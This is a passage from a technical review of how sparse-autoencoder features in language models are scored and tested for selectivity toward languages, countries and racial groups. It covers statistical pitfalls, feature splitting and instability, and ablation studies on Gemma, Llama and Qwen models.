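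### The best of many thousands

For 14 cultures, an autoencoder with 16,384 features gives 229,376 scores per layer, or about 9.6 million across all the layers of Gemma 2 9B.

Suppose no feature in a layer has anything to do with China, so every score for China differs from zero only by sampling error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a given score has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being more than four standard errors above zero. But the largest of 16,384 such scores will on average be almost exactly four standard errors above zero, the second-largest about 3.7 and the tenth about 3.2.

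This decline is gentle, so noise of equal size in every feature can't explain a top feature that scores several times as high as the second, but the noise differs between features. A feature that fires at 100 on 1% of all texts, whatever the country, has a true ν of zero. With 100 texts per country, it has about a 0.3% chance of firing on five or more of China's texts, which would give it a ν of around 4. If a layer has 1,000 such features, about three of them will score almost as high for China as F1.

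The scores of selected features tend to shrink on new texts for the same reason. A measured score is the true score plus an error, and features with large positive errors are more likely to reach the top. The highest-scoring of the 20 features like F4 would score 9.4 on average. On new texts it would average 5, because the positive error that raised its first score wouldn't carry over.

Testing selected features on the texts used to select them is misleading. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons after some manipulation. They then split the neurons by how active they were before the manipulation, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones less so. Chance alone can produce this pattern, since a neuron with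 an unusually low first reading will probably have a higher second one.

*Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of brain activity during memory recall, cites Kriegeskorte and colleagues on double dipping and describes two ways to avoid it. Researchers can select brain regions using an independent dataset or analyse the whole brain. For autoencoders, the equivalents are choosing features using separate texts and reporting results for every feature.

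### Held-out texts, shuffled labels and resampling

Three checks deal with different parts of the problem.

To test features on held-out texts, researchers split the texts into two parts before computing any scores. They use one part to rank the features and choose how many to list, then report the chosen features' scores on the other. Related texts have to stay together, so all translations of a FLORES sentence go in the same part, as do all paraphrases of a question. If a feature's ν falls from 9 to 5 on the held-out texts, 5 is the better estimate.

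Shuffled labels show how high the best score would be by chance:

1. Assign the country labels to the texts at random, keeping the number of texts per country and all activations the same.
2. Compute ν for every feature and record the largest value.
3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Keep the features whose real scores exceed 95% of the recorded maxima.

Because each shuffle uses all the features, this threshold accounts for their number, their correlations and their rare, intense activations. When the texts are translations of one another, researchers should shuffle the language labels within each set. A high score doesn't show what a feature responds to, since even a detector of the word "China" would pass easily.

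Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this test to look for features behind the stock vocabulary that small chat models use when asked about themselves or their interests. They shuffled their samples 200 times and recorded the largest difference in mean activation each time. They note that the feature with the largest difference in the unshuffled data did not top their ranking, which used standardised differences. A threshold on raw differences favours features with large activations, so it might miss F5, which fires at 1 on every China text. Dividing each feature's ν by its standard error before taking the maximum would reduce this problem.

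The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking would change with another sample. Researchers draw 100 texts per country from the existing 100, with replacement, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. They rank the features again, repeat both steps several hundred times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of each feature's ranks. The same procedure gives intervals for scores. If F4 fired on five China texts in the original sample, its interval for ν would run from 1 to 10, compared with 4 to 6 for F1.

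Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 500 such samples and counted how often each feature stayed among the top 50. Their main features stayed there in all 500. They ran this check on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B but not on Gemma 2 2B, where one of the compared groups had only 47 examples and stability was more doubtful.

The bootstrap doesn't correct for selection. A feature that scored high by chance in the original sample will score high in most of the resamples too, because they are all drawn from the same texts. Even if the interval for a feature's rank is narrow, the feature still needs to be tested on held-out texts.

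### Which studies used separate texts

| Study | Texts for choosing features | Texts for testing them |
|---|---|---|
| Andrylie and colleagues | Training sets of FLORES+, PAWS-X and XNLI | FLORES+ test set and WiLI-2018, a separate dataset for identifying languages |
| Deng and colleagues | First 100 FLORES sentences per language | 500 other FLORES sentences for steering, unclear for ablation |
| Khanuja and colleagues | 4,334 assertions about countries | Creative-writing prompts |
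| Zou and colleagues | Cultural Probe Corpus | Multiple-choice questions, with no separation stated |

Andrylie and colleagues have the strongest design, because WiLI-2018 is a different corpus rather than another part of the same one. Zhao and colleagues also used separate questions to select and test their neurons.

The passage about the 500 new sentences in Deng and colleagues' appendix discusses steering vectors but cites the section on the ablation experiment, so it is unclear which experiment used them. In either case, the charts of the highest values of ν use the same 100 sentences as the ranking, so those values are probably somewhat too high. The bias should be small for a feature that fires throughout a language, because its activation varies little from sentence to sentence.

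If Zou and colleagues used the same questions to select features and to test them, the problem would be milder than testing ν on the texts that produced it. They selected features by activation and tested them by the accuracy of the model's answers, and a high activation doesn't guarantee an effect on accuracy. But a feature that happened to activate strongly on those questions would probably also matter more for answering them than for answering new ones.

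Khanuja and colleagues tested on new texts but added another selection step. For each country, they chose the smallest steering strength at which the steered text was still fluent and scored higher for cultural faithfulness than text from a prompt naming the country. They then reported how often steering beat such prompts. They don't mention using separate prompts to choose the strength, so part of steering's advantage may come from this choice.

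### Selecting from CANDLE alone

A selection can depend heavily on the dataset. In an appendix, Khanuja and colleagues repeated their selection for Gemma 2 2B using only the original CANDLE assertions, without those that GPT-4.1 wrote. Of the 4,473 features this selected, 888 were also in the selection from the full dataset.

The appendix calls the 4,473 features 37.4% of "the total feature set of 11,961" without explaining that total. It is most likely the number of features selected from the full dataset. It can't be the number in the autoencoders, since even the narrower ones have 425,984 over the model's 26 layers. If it were the number of features on either list, the full dataset would have yielded 8,376. But the appendix reports that 1.02% of the full-data selection came from layer 2, and no whole number of features out of 8,376 rounds to that percentage.

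On this reading, the shared features make up 20% of the CANDLE selection and 7% of the full one. Two random lists of these lengths would share about 126 of the 425,984 features, so the overlap is well above chance. Still, four out of five features selected from CANDLE alone were no longer selected when the researchers added the other assertions.

Khanuja and colleagues report that the features with the most mutual information were largely the same in both selections, with most differences further down the ranking. They don't say how many features they count as the top or how closely the two sets agreed. The two datasets aren't independent, because the CANDLE assertions make up about half of the full dataset. Some of the stable features could also be name detectors.

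The comparison also changes both the number and kind of texts, so it doesn't isolate sampling error. A test that isolates it would randomly split the full dataset into two halves with the same mix of assertions and select features from each.

A ranking can change even if the texts stay the same, because retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across training runs when 64 features were active per token, but almost none were stable when 256 were active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the features with the largest ablation effects often differ between runs.

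### Comparing scores from different layers

Raw values of ν aren't comparable across layers, because activations differ in size. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to get longer with depth, and features need larger activations to reconstruct them.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the average length of the residual vector varies greatly between models. It was 1,577 at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, 772 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and 35 at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. If a feature's direction has length one, an activation of 5 adds a vector whose length is 0.3% of that average in Qwen, 0.6% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. Zou and colleagues' remark that activations below 1 are negligible therefore can't hold equally for Gemma and Llama, or for every layer of either.

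To compare ν across layers, researchers can divide it by the average length of each layer's vectors, which gives the size of the contribution relative to the whole. They can also divide by a measure of the feature's typical activation. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with the root mean square (the square root of the average squared activation) to check rankings based on changes in activation. It leaves out features that are almost never active, because dividing by a tiny number would inflate their scores.

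For the five invented features, dividing ν by the root mean square over all four countries' texts gives 2 for F5, 1.41 for F1, 0.67 for F2, 0.45 for F4 and 0.12 for F3. F5 moves from last place to first, and F1 and F4 no longer tie. So the division changes the order within a layer as well, and the new score no longer measures how much a feature contributes to the vector.

Mutual information doesn't depend on scale if researchers count only whether a feature fired, or group each feature's activations relative to its own range. Khanuja and colleagues could then rank features from all layers together. But their ranking for each country also uses the difference in mean activation, which does depend on scale. This may partly explain why so many of their country features in Gemma 2 9B come from late layers. In Gemma 2 2B, where they report the features selected by mutual information alone, the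 last layer supplied 3.17% of the features, slightly less than the 3.8% that an even spread over 26 layers would give.

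## How the autoencoder splits, hides or misses group information

A selectivity score can only rank the features that an autoencoder provides. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model can divide the same information into features differently, which changes the scores even on the same texts.

### Splitting

Suppose a narrow autoencoder has one feature for China, which fires at 5 on every text about China and on no other text. Half of those texts are about food and half about politics. A wider autoencoder could have two features instead, one firing at 5 on the food texts and the other at 5 on the politics texts. With the same four countries as before, the scores are:

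| Feature | ν | Margin | Mutual information (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China in general | 5 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Chinese food | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Chinese politics | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Both new features rank below F2 by ν, although F2 is just as active on Japan as on China. Normalised contrast and entropy don't change, because both features still fire only for China. The information hasn't changed either. The two values of ν add up to 5, and a classifier that uses both features can still identify every text about China.

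Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a split in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 7112 responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 to words that start with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. A large improvement after adding a feature suggests that it covers part of the concept that the earlier features missed.

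The same test would work for countries, but it needs a comparison between autoencoders of different widths, because features for mooncakes and for the Communist Party would also predict China better together than alone, even if no autoencoder had ever combined them into one feature.

When a feature splits, the resulting features can fall below a minimum firing rate. A Thai feature that fires on 18% of Thai tokens passes SAE-LAPE's 10% rule, but if it splits into two features that each fire on 9%, both fail. The number of features that pass for a group is therefore a poor measure of how much information the model contains about that group.

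### Absorption

The parts of a split feature are usually easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice, because a feature that looks general doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 identifies words starting with "s" with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fires instead.

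An experiment tested whether feature 1085 had taken over the information about the first letter by setting features to zero one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. Removing the "starts with S" part of its direction beforehand made the effect almost disappear.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Every mention of Beijing is also a mention of something Chinese. Suppose the vector for "Beijing" has a China part and a Beijing part, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Separate features for the two parts need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The general China feature then has to stay off, or the reconstruction would contain too much of the China part.

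Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the second concept occurred only with the first, the feature for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present, and the direction of the second feature became a mixture of both concepts.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the width or sparsity didn't solve the problem. The tests covered the first letters of words, not countries. But a country and its cities form the same kind of hierarchy, so group features are likely candidates for absorption.

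If the general China feature doesn't fire on "Beijing", its measured firing rate falls. Suppose it would otherwise fire at 5 on all 100 texts about China, but 40 of them mention only Beijing. Its firing rate drops from 100% to 60% and its ν from 5 to 3. A gap of just 3% would make a language feature fail SAE-LAPE's 98% rule. Max pooling helps if a text also contains other words that activate the general feature.

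Absorption could also distort the culture-injection effect, Δ. If a feature for the word "China" absorbs the general feature, the general feature fires on other Chinese content but not on the country's name. Adding the name to a prompt would then barely change the general feature's activation, so a researcher who requires a high Δ would discard that feature.

The autoencoder's sparsity also affects which errors its features make. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, when few features were active per token, letter features tended to be usually right when they fired but to miss many cases. When many were active, letter features tended to miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often. Zou and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both chose very sparse autoencoders, so their group features may miss more cases. Researchers can look for missed cases by training a linear classifier on the model's full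 vectors and examining the texts that it classifies correctly but the feature misses.

### Training again from a different seed

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied the seed while keeping the model, data and data order the same. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

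Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small research model, had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight, though many of these unmatched features were still easy to interpret. A country feature with a clear description may therefore not appear in another autoencoder for the same model.

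In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a match for it and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares several types of autoencoder with 16,384 features each.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
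|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

In the main setting, TopK with 64 active features, the average feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the two studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. More training made features more stable up to a point, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

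The unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to surface patterns. Descriptions of 38.9% of them mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Retraining is therefore more likely to lose a feature for a fragment of a country's name than one for the country's institutions, although neither study tested group features.

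When a feature fails to reappear, the information may still be there. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different autoencoders covered much the same region of the model's space, even though the individual directions differed. For example, one autoencoder could have three features at right angles, with directions $a$, $b$ and $c$. Another could have these directions instead:

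$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2a+2b-c), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2a-b+2c), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-a+2b+2c)$$

Each new direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.67 with any old one, so no feature counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Real autoencoders are more constrained because their activations can't be negative, but they can also divide a region in different ways.

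The Gemma studies can't show how much the random seed affects group features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same seed. Resampling the texts measures sampling error but not the effect of the seed, because every sample passes through the same autoencoder. To measure that effect, researchers would need to train several autoencoders with different seeds and compare the directions of their top-ranked features.

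### Groups that are rare in the training text

An autoencoder may have no feature for a group that appears rarely in its training text. Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so a feature's value depends on how often it helps as well as how much. Suppose a feature for Assam would reduce the squared error by 100 on one token in a million, while a feature for a style of bracket would reduce it by 1 on one token in a hundred. Averaged over all tokens, the Assam feature would reduce the error by 0.0001 and the bracket feature by 0.01, which is 100 times as much.

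The main obstacle to representing rare groups is the autoencoder's limited number of features. The sparsity penalty matters less, because a feature that fires only on Assam incurs the penalty only there. A wider autoencoder has room for rarer groups, but it may also split common ones across more features.

Some training methods can also mistake rare features for dead ones. Gerasimov and colleagues treated a feature as dead if it hadn't fired for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. An extra loss then trained dead features to reconstruct whatever the others had missed. A feature that fires on one token in a million would go that long without firing about 85% of the time, so the method would often treat a working Assam feature as dead.

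If the autoencoder has no feature for Assam, a text about Assam may activate features for India, tea and rivers, and the rest of the text's content ends up in the reconstruction error. Assam's highest ν would then be low because those features also respond to other groups, regardless of how much information about Assam the model encodes.

The evidence for this is indirect. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the features that fired least often had no match in any other autoencoder, although many unmatched features fired quite often. A more direct test would count how often each group appears in the autoencoder's training text and compare the counts with the groups' highest scores.

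### Mortgage applications with different names

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for race features in Gemma 3 12B and found none, even though the model's vectors contained information about race. They wrote 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans.

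The model approved applications at almost the same rate for both groups, 27.27% for White-associated names and 27.13% for Black-associated names. In 12 pairs it approved only the application with the White-associated name, and in 10 only the one with the Black-associated name.

Its internal vectors did differ between the two groups. The researchers took the vector at the last token of each prompt, where the model produces its decision, and calculated the average difference between the groups. The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. In layers 24 and 46, it was about 1% of the length of the vectors.

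To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the model's vectors for 32 approved applications with White-associated names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into rejections. The effect was much smaller for the other combinations of name, decision and direction. Differences between two sets of names associated with the same race were also much smaller and flipped far fewer decisions, so ordinary variation between names doesn't explain the result.

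The difference is 1% of the size of the original vector, so adding 40 times the difference is a large change, about 40% of that size. The test shows that the race direction can change decisions, but not that the model used it on the unmodified applications, where the approval rates were almost equal.

To look for individual features, Tripathy and Buckmann applied Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders with about 16,000 features to layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they fitted a regression of this form:

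$$f_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \, \text{Black}_i + \text{controls}_i + \text{error}_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on application $i$, and $\text{Black}_i$ is 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 otherwise. The controls are credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The researchers ranked the features by the absolute value of $\beta_j$.

This is close to the mean-difference score. Both applications in a pair have the same values for every control, so $\beta_j$ equals the difference between the feature's mean activations on the two groups, which is ν for a comparison of two groups. The controls make the estimate more precise but don't change it.

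Some features activated differently for the two groups, but none of them had a meaning related to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that 16,000 features may be too few to capture it.

A calculation shows how the first could work. If 400 features have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and each has a difference of 1, their combined difference vector has length $\sqrt{400} = 20$. Adding this vector to the model's activations uses all 400 contributions at once, while a ranking lists 400 separate features with small scores.

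The researchers could test the explanations by passing both groups' vectors through the autoencoder and averaging the reconstructed vectors for each group. If the difference between these averages matched the difference between the original averages, the group information would be present but spread across the features. If most of the difference disappeared, the autoencoder would have missed the information.

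The choice of token is another possible explanation. If the autoencoder analysis used the last token, as the study's other measurements did, it would have missed any feature that fires only on the applicant's name. The model could combine the name with the financial details before the last token and represent the result in some other form.

### A race feature in clinical notes

A different study, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), found a clear race feature with autoencoders of about the same width. Ahsan and Wallace used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of health records, for patients recorded as Black or White. They took each feature's maximum activation over a summary and trained a classifier to predict the patient's race from these values, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

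In both models, the feature that best predicted race responded to references to African-American ethnicity. On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Besides the words "Black" and "African-American", it fired on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension, and on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

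Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, but those mentions could still explain much of the score. If a tenth of the summaries were about Black patients and no others mentioned race, a feature that fired only on the mentions would have an AUROC of about 0.72. Recalculating the score without the summaries that mention race would show how much the other associations contribute.

The feature also affected the models' output. When Ahsan and Wallace increased its activation, the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one. Increasing the activation of a feature for White patients changed the share by −0.01 and 0.09. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. Setting the feature to zero reduced the share of Black patients in invented case descriptions of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, but on more realistic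 clinical tasks these interventions didn't reliably reduce bias.

So an autoencoder with about 16,000 features can have a race feature, at least in Gemma 2. This weakens the width explanation for the mortgage study's result but doesn't rule it out, because the studies used different models and kinds of text. A discharge summary can mention ethnicity directly and contains many related details, while the mortgage applications indicated race only through a name.

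The clinical study also shows that a feature's description may not fit a different kind of text. Neuronpedia describes feature 14880 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B as responding to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but on the discharge summaries it often fired on heart-valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write new descriptions based on clinical text. A feature with no obvious racial meaning in general text could likewise respond to racial associations in mortgage applications.

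### Resisting a false norm

Arif and colleagues also used autoencoder features to predict whether a model would resist a false norm about a named country by giving advice that follows the documented custom. They compared these predictions with ones made from the model's full vector just before it began to answer.

Predictions were ranked separately within each country. A feature that only identifies Indonesia would score no better than chance, because it doesn't distinguish answers about Indonesia that will resist from those that won't. A feature that predicts resistance equally well everywhere, on the other hand, could have a ν of zero for every country. The results therefore measure how well features predict a decision, not how selective they are for a country. The table shows AUROCs for the layers with figures in the text.

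| Model | Best single feature | All active features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.83–0.87 | Chart only | 0.91–0.92 |

The Qwen figures are for layer 34 onwards. Arif and colleagues also tested the five most predictive features together but show those results only in a chart.

In Llama and Gemma, the best single feature captures less than half of the full vector's advantage over chance. All the active features together capture about 80% of that advantage in Llama and 88% in Gemma. So most of the information is in the features but spread over several of them, and the autoencoder misses the rest. In Qwen, one feature captures roughly 80% or more of the advantage.

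The autoencoders for Llama and Gemma also reconstruct these vectors poorly. At almost every layer, the reconstruction error was larger than the variation between the vectors for different prompts, so replacing every vector with the average one would have given a smaller error. This may be because all the vectors come from the same position in the prompt and differ little. Features can still predict resistance, because an error that is the same for every prompt doesn't hide the differences between prompts.

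Even the strong Qwen feature isn't specific to false claims. With a false norm, it was active on 89% of the answers that resisted and 37% of those that didn't. With a true norm, it was active on 65% of the answers that didn't match the norm and 17% of those that did. It seems to signal that the model is about to depart from the claim in the prompt, whether true or false. Turning the feature off left the resistance rate at 46.2%, and turning it on raised the rate only to 49.5%. A single feature can therefore indicate a decision that depends mostly on other parts of the vector.

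A search that finds no selective feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Before claiming the model lacks it, researchers should also test a classifier on the full vectors from new texts. If the classifier can identify the group, the information is there, but the features have split it, spread it out or missed it. If it can't, the claim is stronger, though still limited to the layers, token positions and kind of classifier they tried.

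## What happens when selective features are removed

A selectivity score shows that a feature is more active when the model reads the target group's texts, but not that later layers use the feature. To test whether the model depends on it, researchers remove the feature while the model is running and measure what gets worse. In *The Culture Within*, for instance, one Qwen feature predicted well whether the model would resist a false norm, yet turning it off left the resistance rate unchanged.

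### Two ways to remove a feature

The simpler way is to subtract the feature's contribution from the model's vector:

$$x' = x - f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. On tokens where the feature is silent, this changes nothing.

Deng and colleagues used directional ablation instead, which other researchers had developed to study why chat models refuse requests:

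$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

The vector $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, and $\hat{d}^{\top}x$ is how far $x$ extends along it. Subtracting their product from $x$ removes $x$'s entire component in that direction, whether it came from this feature, another feature or the reconstruction error.

Directional ablation can change the model's activations even on texts where the feature does not fire. Suppose a feature for China has the direction (1, 0) and a feature for cooking has the direction (0.6, 0.8). On a text about Greek food, only the cooking feature fires, at 10, so the vector is (6, 8). Subtracting the China feature's contribution, which is zero here, leaves the vector unchanged. Directional ablation removes everything along the China direction, leaving (0, 8). This weakens and distorts the information about cooking, so the model may do worse on Greek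 food even though the China feature never fired.

Directional ablation can also remove relevant information that the feature misses. For example, a more specific feature for Beijing may activate on "Beijing" in place of the China feature, even though the vector contains information about China. Removing that information too makes directional ablation a better test of whether the model uses the direction, but a worse test of the feature that the researchers scored.

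Both methods can also remove far more than the difference between groups. Feature F3 from the worked example fires at 45 on texts about China and at 40 on all others, so removing it lowers its activation by at least 40 on every text. Setting it to 40 everywhere would remove only the extra 5 on texts about China.

### Loss in the target language

Deng and colleagues removed the top two features by ν for each language, one layer at a time, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If that probability is 25%, the loss on the token is 1.39.

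Removing these features raised the loss much more in the target language than in the others, by an amount that varied widely between layers. The researchers concluded that the model loses ability only in that language.

Part of this result follows from how Deng and colleagues chose the features. Subtracting the activation of a feature that fires only on French can't affect Thai text, so any damage must be to French. Directional ablation can also change the vectors for text in other languages, but usually by less, because they have smaller components along a French feature's direction. The size of the damage to French is more informative, but interpreting it requires a comparison with removing other features that are equally active on French text but not selective for it. Deng and colleagues describe no such test. If removing those features raised the French loss just as much, the damage would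 show only that large changes to a vector are harmful.

Averaging the loss over all "other languages" can also hide damage to one closely related language. If the loss rose by 0.9 in Spanish and not at all in the eight others, the average rise would be only 0.1. In a separate test on French features, the researchers reported Spanish and Japanese individually. The Japanese loss barely changed at any layer, but the Spanish loss changed substantially at some of the layers where French and Spanish share a top feature.

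### Removing two French features together

In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Deng and colleagues call these features synergistic. For Spanish and Japanese, the effect of removing both features was about equal to the sum of their separate effects.

One explanation is that each feature can partly replace the other. In a hypothetical case, removing either feature might raise the loss by 0.1 because the other still signals French, while removing both might raise it by 0.6. Testing one feature at a time would then make both look unimportant.

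The loss could also behave this way without any special relationship between the features. If the loss grows with the square of the disturbance to the model's output, and the two removals disturb the output equally and in the same direction, removing both features raises the loss four times as much as removing either one, by 0.4 instead of 0.1. The comparison with Japanese doesn't rule this out, since the sum of two effects near zero is also near zero. A better comparison would be with pairs of unselective features whose individual removal damages French as much as removing each French feature does.

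The paper also states the finding more broadly than its evidence supports. Its abstract says some languages have synergistic features, but its discussion claims this for any language.

### Suppressing a language in every layer

Andrylie and colleagues tested the features they had selected by firing rate, an average of 36 per language, in Llama 3.2 1B. They suppressed all of a language's features in all 16 layers at once:

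$$x' = x + \alpha\,z_j^{\max}\,d_j$$

Here $z_j^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in the texts, and α was −0.2 in the main test. If a feature's maximum is 10, this subtracts twice the feature's direction from every token, even in languages where the feature never fires. Damage limited to the target language would therefore be more meaningful here than in the previous experiment.

Suppressing a language's features mainly raised the model's perplexity on that language and had relatively little effect on the other 14. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Suppressing language-specific neurons had a weaker and less selective effect. English was an exception, perhaps because the firing-rate rule excludes many of its features.

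For comparison, they suppressed features shared by all 15 languages. The table shows the resulting perplexities for six of the languages.

| | English | French | Hindi | Bulgarian | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.09 | 18.37 | 9.92 | 21.35 | 61.50 | 49.43 |
| α = −0.2 | 40.98 | 18.71 | 10.19 | 22.84 | 65.41 | 53.29 |
| α = −0.4 | 44.06 | 20.21 | 11.23 | 26.92 | 77.42 | 61.77 |

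Perplexity rises in all 15 languages, but at α = −0.4 the increase is 10% in English and French and 26% in Bulgarian and Turkish. Andrylie and colleagues nonetheless describe the effect as even across languages.

The table also shows why raw changes in perplexity are hard to compare. A rise of 10 would double Hindi's perplexity but add only 16% to Turkish's. The researchers' heatmap for language-specific features shows raw changes on a colour scale that runs to 1,000, so a serious loss in English, such as a rise from 40 to 80, would look slight.

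### Accuracy when another language's features are suppressed

A second experiment suggests that the damage to other languages can be serious. Andrylie and colleagues ran the model on XWinograd, which tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to. Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They again used α = −0.2 in all layers. Each row of the table shows the accuracy, in percent, after suppressing one language's features.

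| Features suppressed | English | French | Japanese | Portuguese | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 66.2 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| English | 52.0 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 48.6 |
| French | 81.2 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 58.1 | 64.7 |
| Japanese | 51.7 | 47.0 | 51.7 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 48.6 |
| Portuguese | 51.2 | 42.2 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 48.0 |
| Russian | 57.7 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
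| Chinese | 59.2 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 53.0 |

If the features' effects were specific to their language, accuracy in each language would be lowest when that language's own features were suppressed (the diagonal of the table). This happens only for Japanese, by a margin of just 0.3 points. Suppressing Japanese features lowers English accuracy from 81.3% to 51.7%, slightly more than suppressing English features does. Suppressing French features has almost no effect on accuracy in any of the languages, including French.

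Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because the languages start at different levels above chance. English starts 31 points above and Russian only 10, so the same loss of ability would look much larger in English.

When the researchers suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, accuracy hardly changed, and they call the differences negligible. However, the two largest drops both occurred when a language's own features were suppressed. French fell from 65.1% to 60.2% and Portuguese from 66.2% to 60.5%, while every other combination lost less than two points. Language-specific features would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The French drop amounts to four of 83 questions and the Portuguese drop to 15 of 263, and the other four languages lost at most half a point without their own features.

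The French result is also puzzling because suppressing French features in more layers did less damage. This may be chance, since there were so few questions. Andrylie and colleagues take the two experiments together as a sign that language features affect perplexity but don't reliably affect task performance.

### Ten features in layer 23

Zou and colleagues report the largest published effect for cultures. They removed the top one, five or ten features from Gemma 2 9B, one layer at a time, and tested the model on four-option multiple-choice questions about cultures, where guessing gives 25%. Removing ten features from layer 23 lowered average accuracy from about 57% to 31%, a loss of roughly four fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Layers 22 to 26 were the most sensitive, while removals in layers 0 to 10 and 35 to 40 had little effect. Removing the same number of random features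 barely changed accuracy in any layer.

The researchers conclude from this that the features are necessary for cultural reasoning and that layers 22 to 26 are a bottleneck for cultural knowledge. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but both conclusions depend on which features they removed.

They apparently picked the most active features, not those with the highest ν. Of the five invented features, F3 would then be removed first. The ten most active features in a real layer could include ones that respond to the start of a text, to lists of options or to questions in general. Removing those would hurt performance on almost any multiple-choice test.

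The removal method is also unclear. The paper gives the formula for directional ablation but then describes setting the top features to zero, which usually means subtracting their activations.

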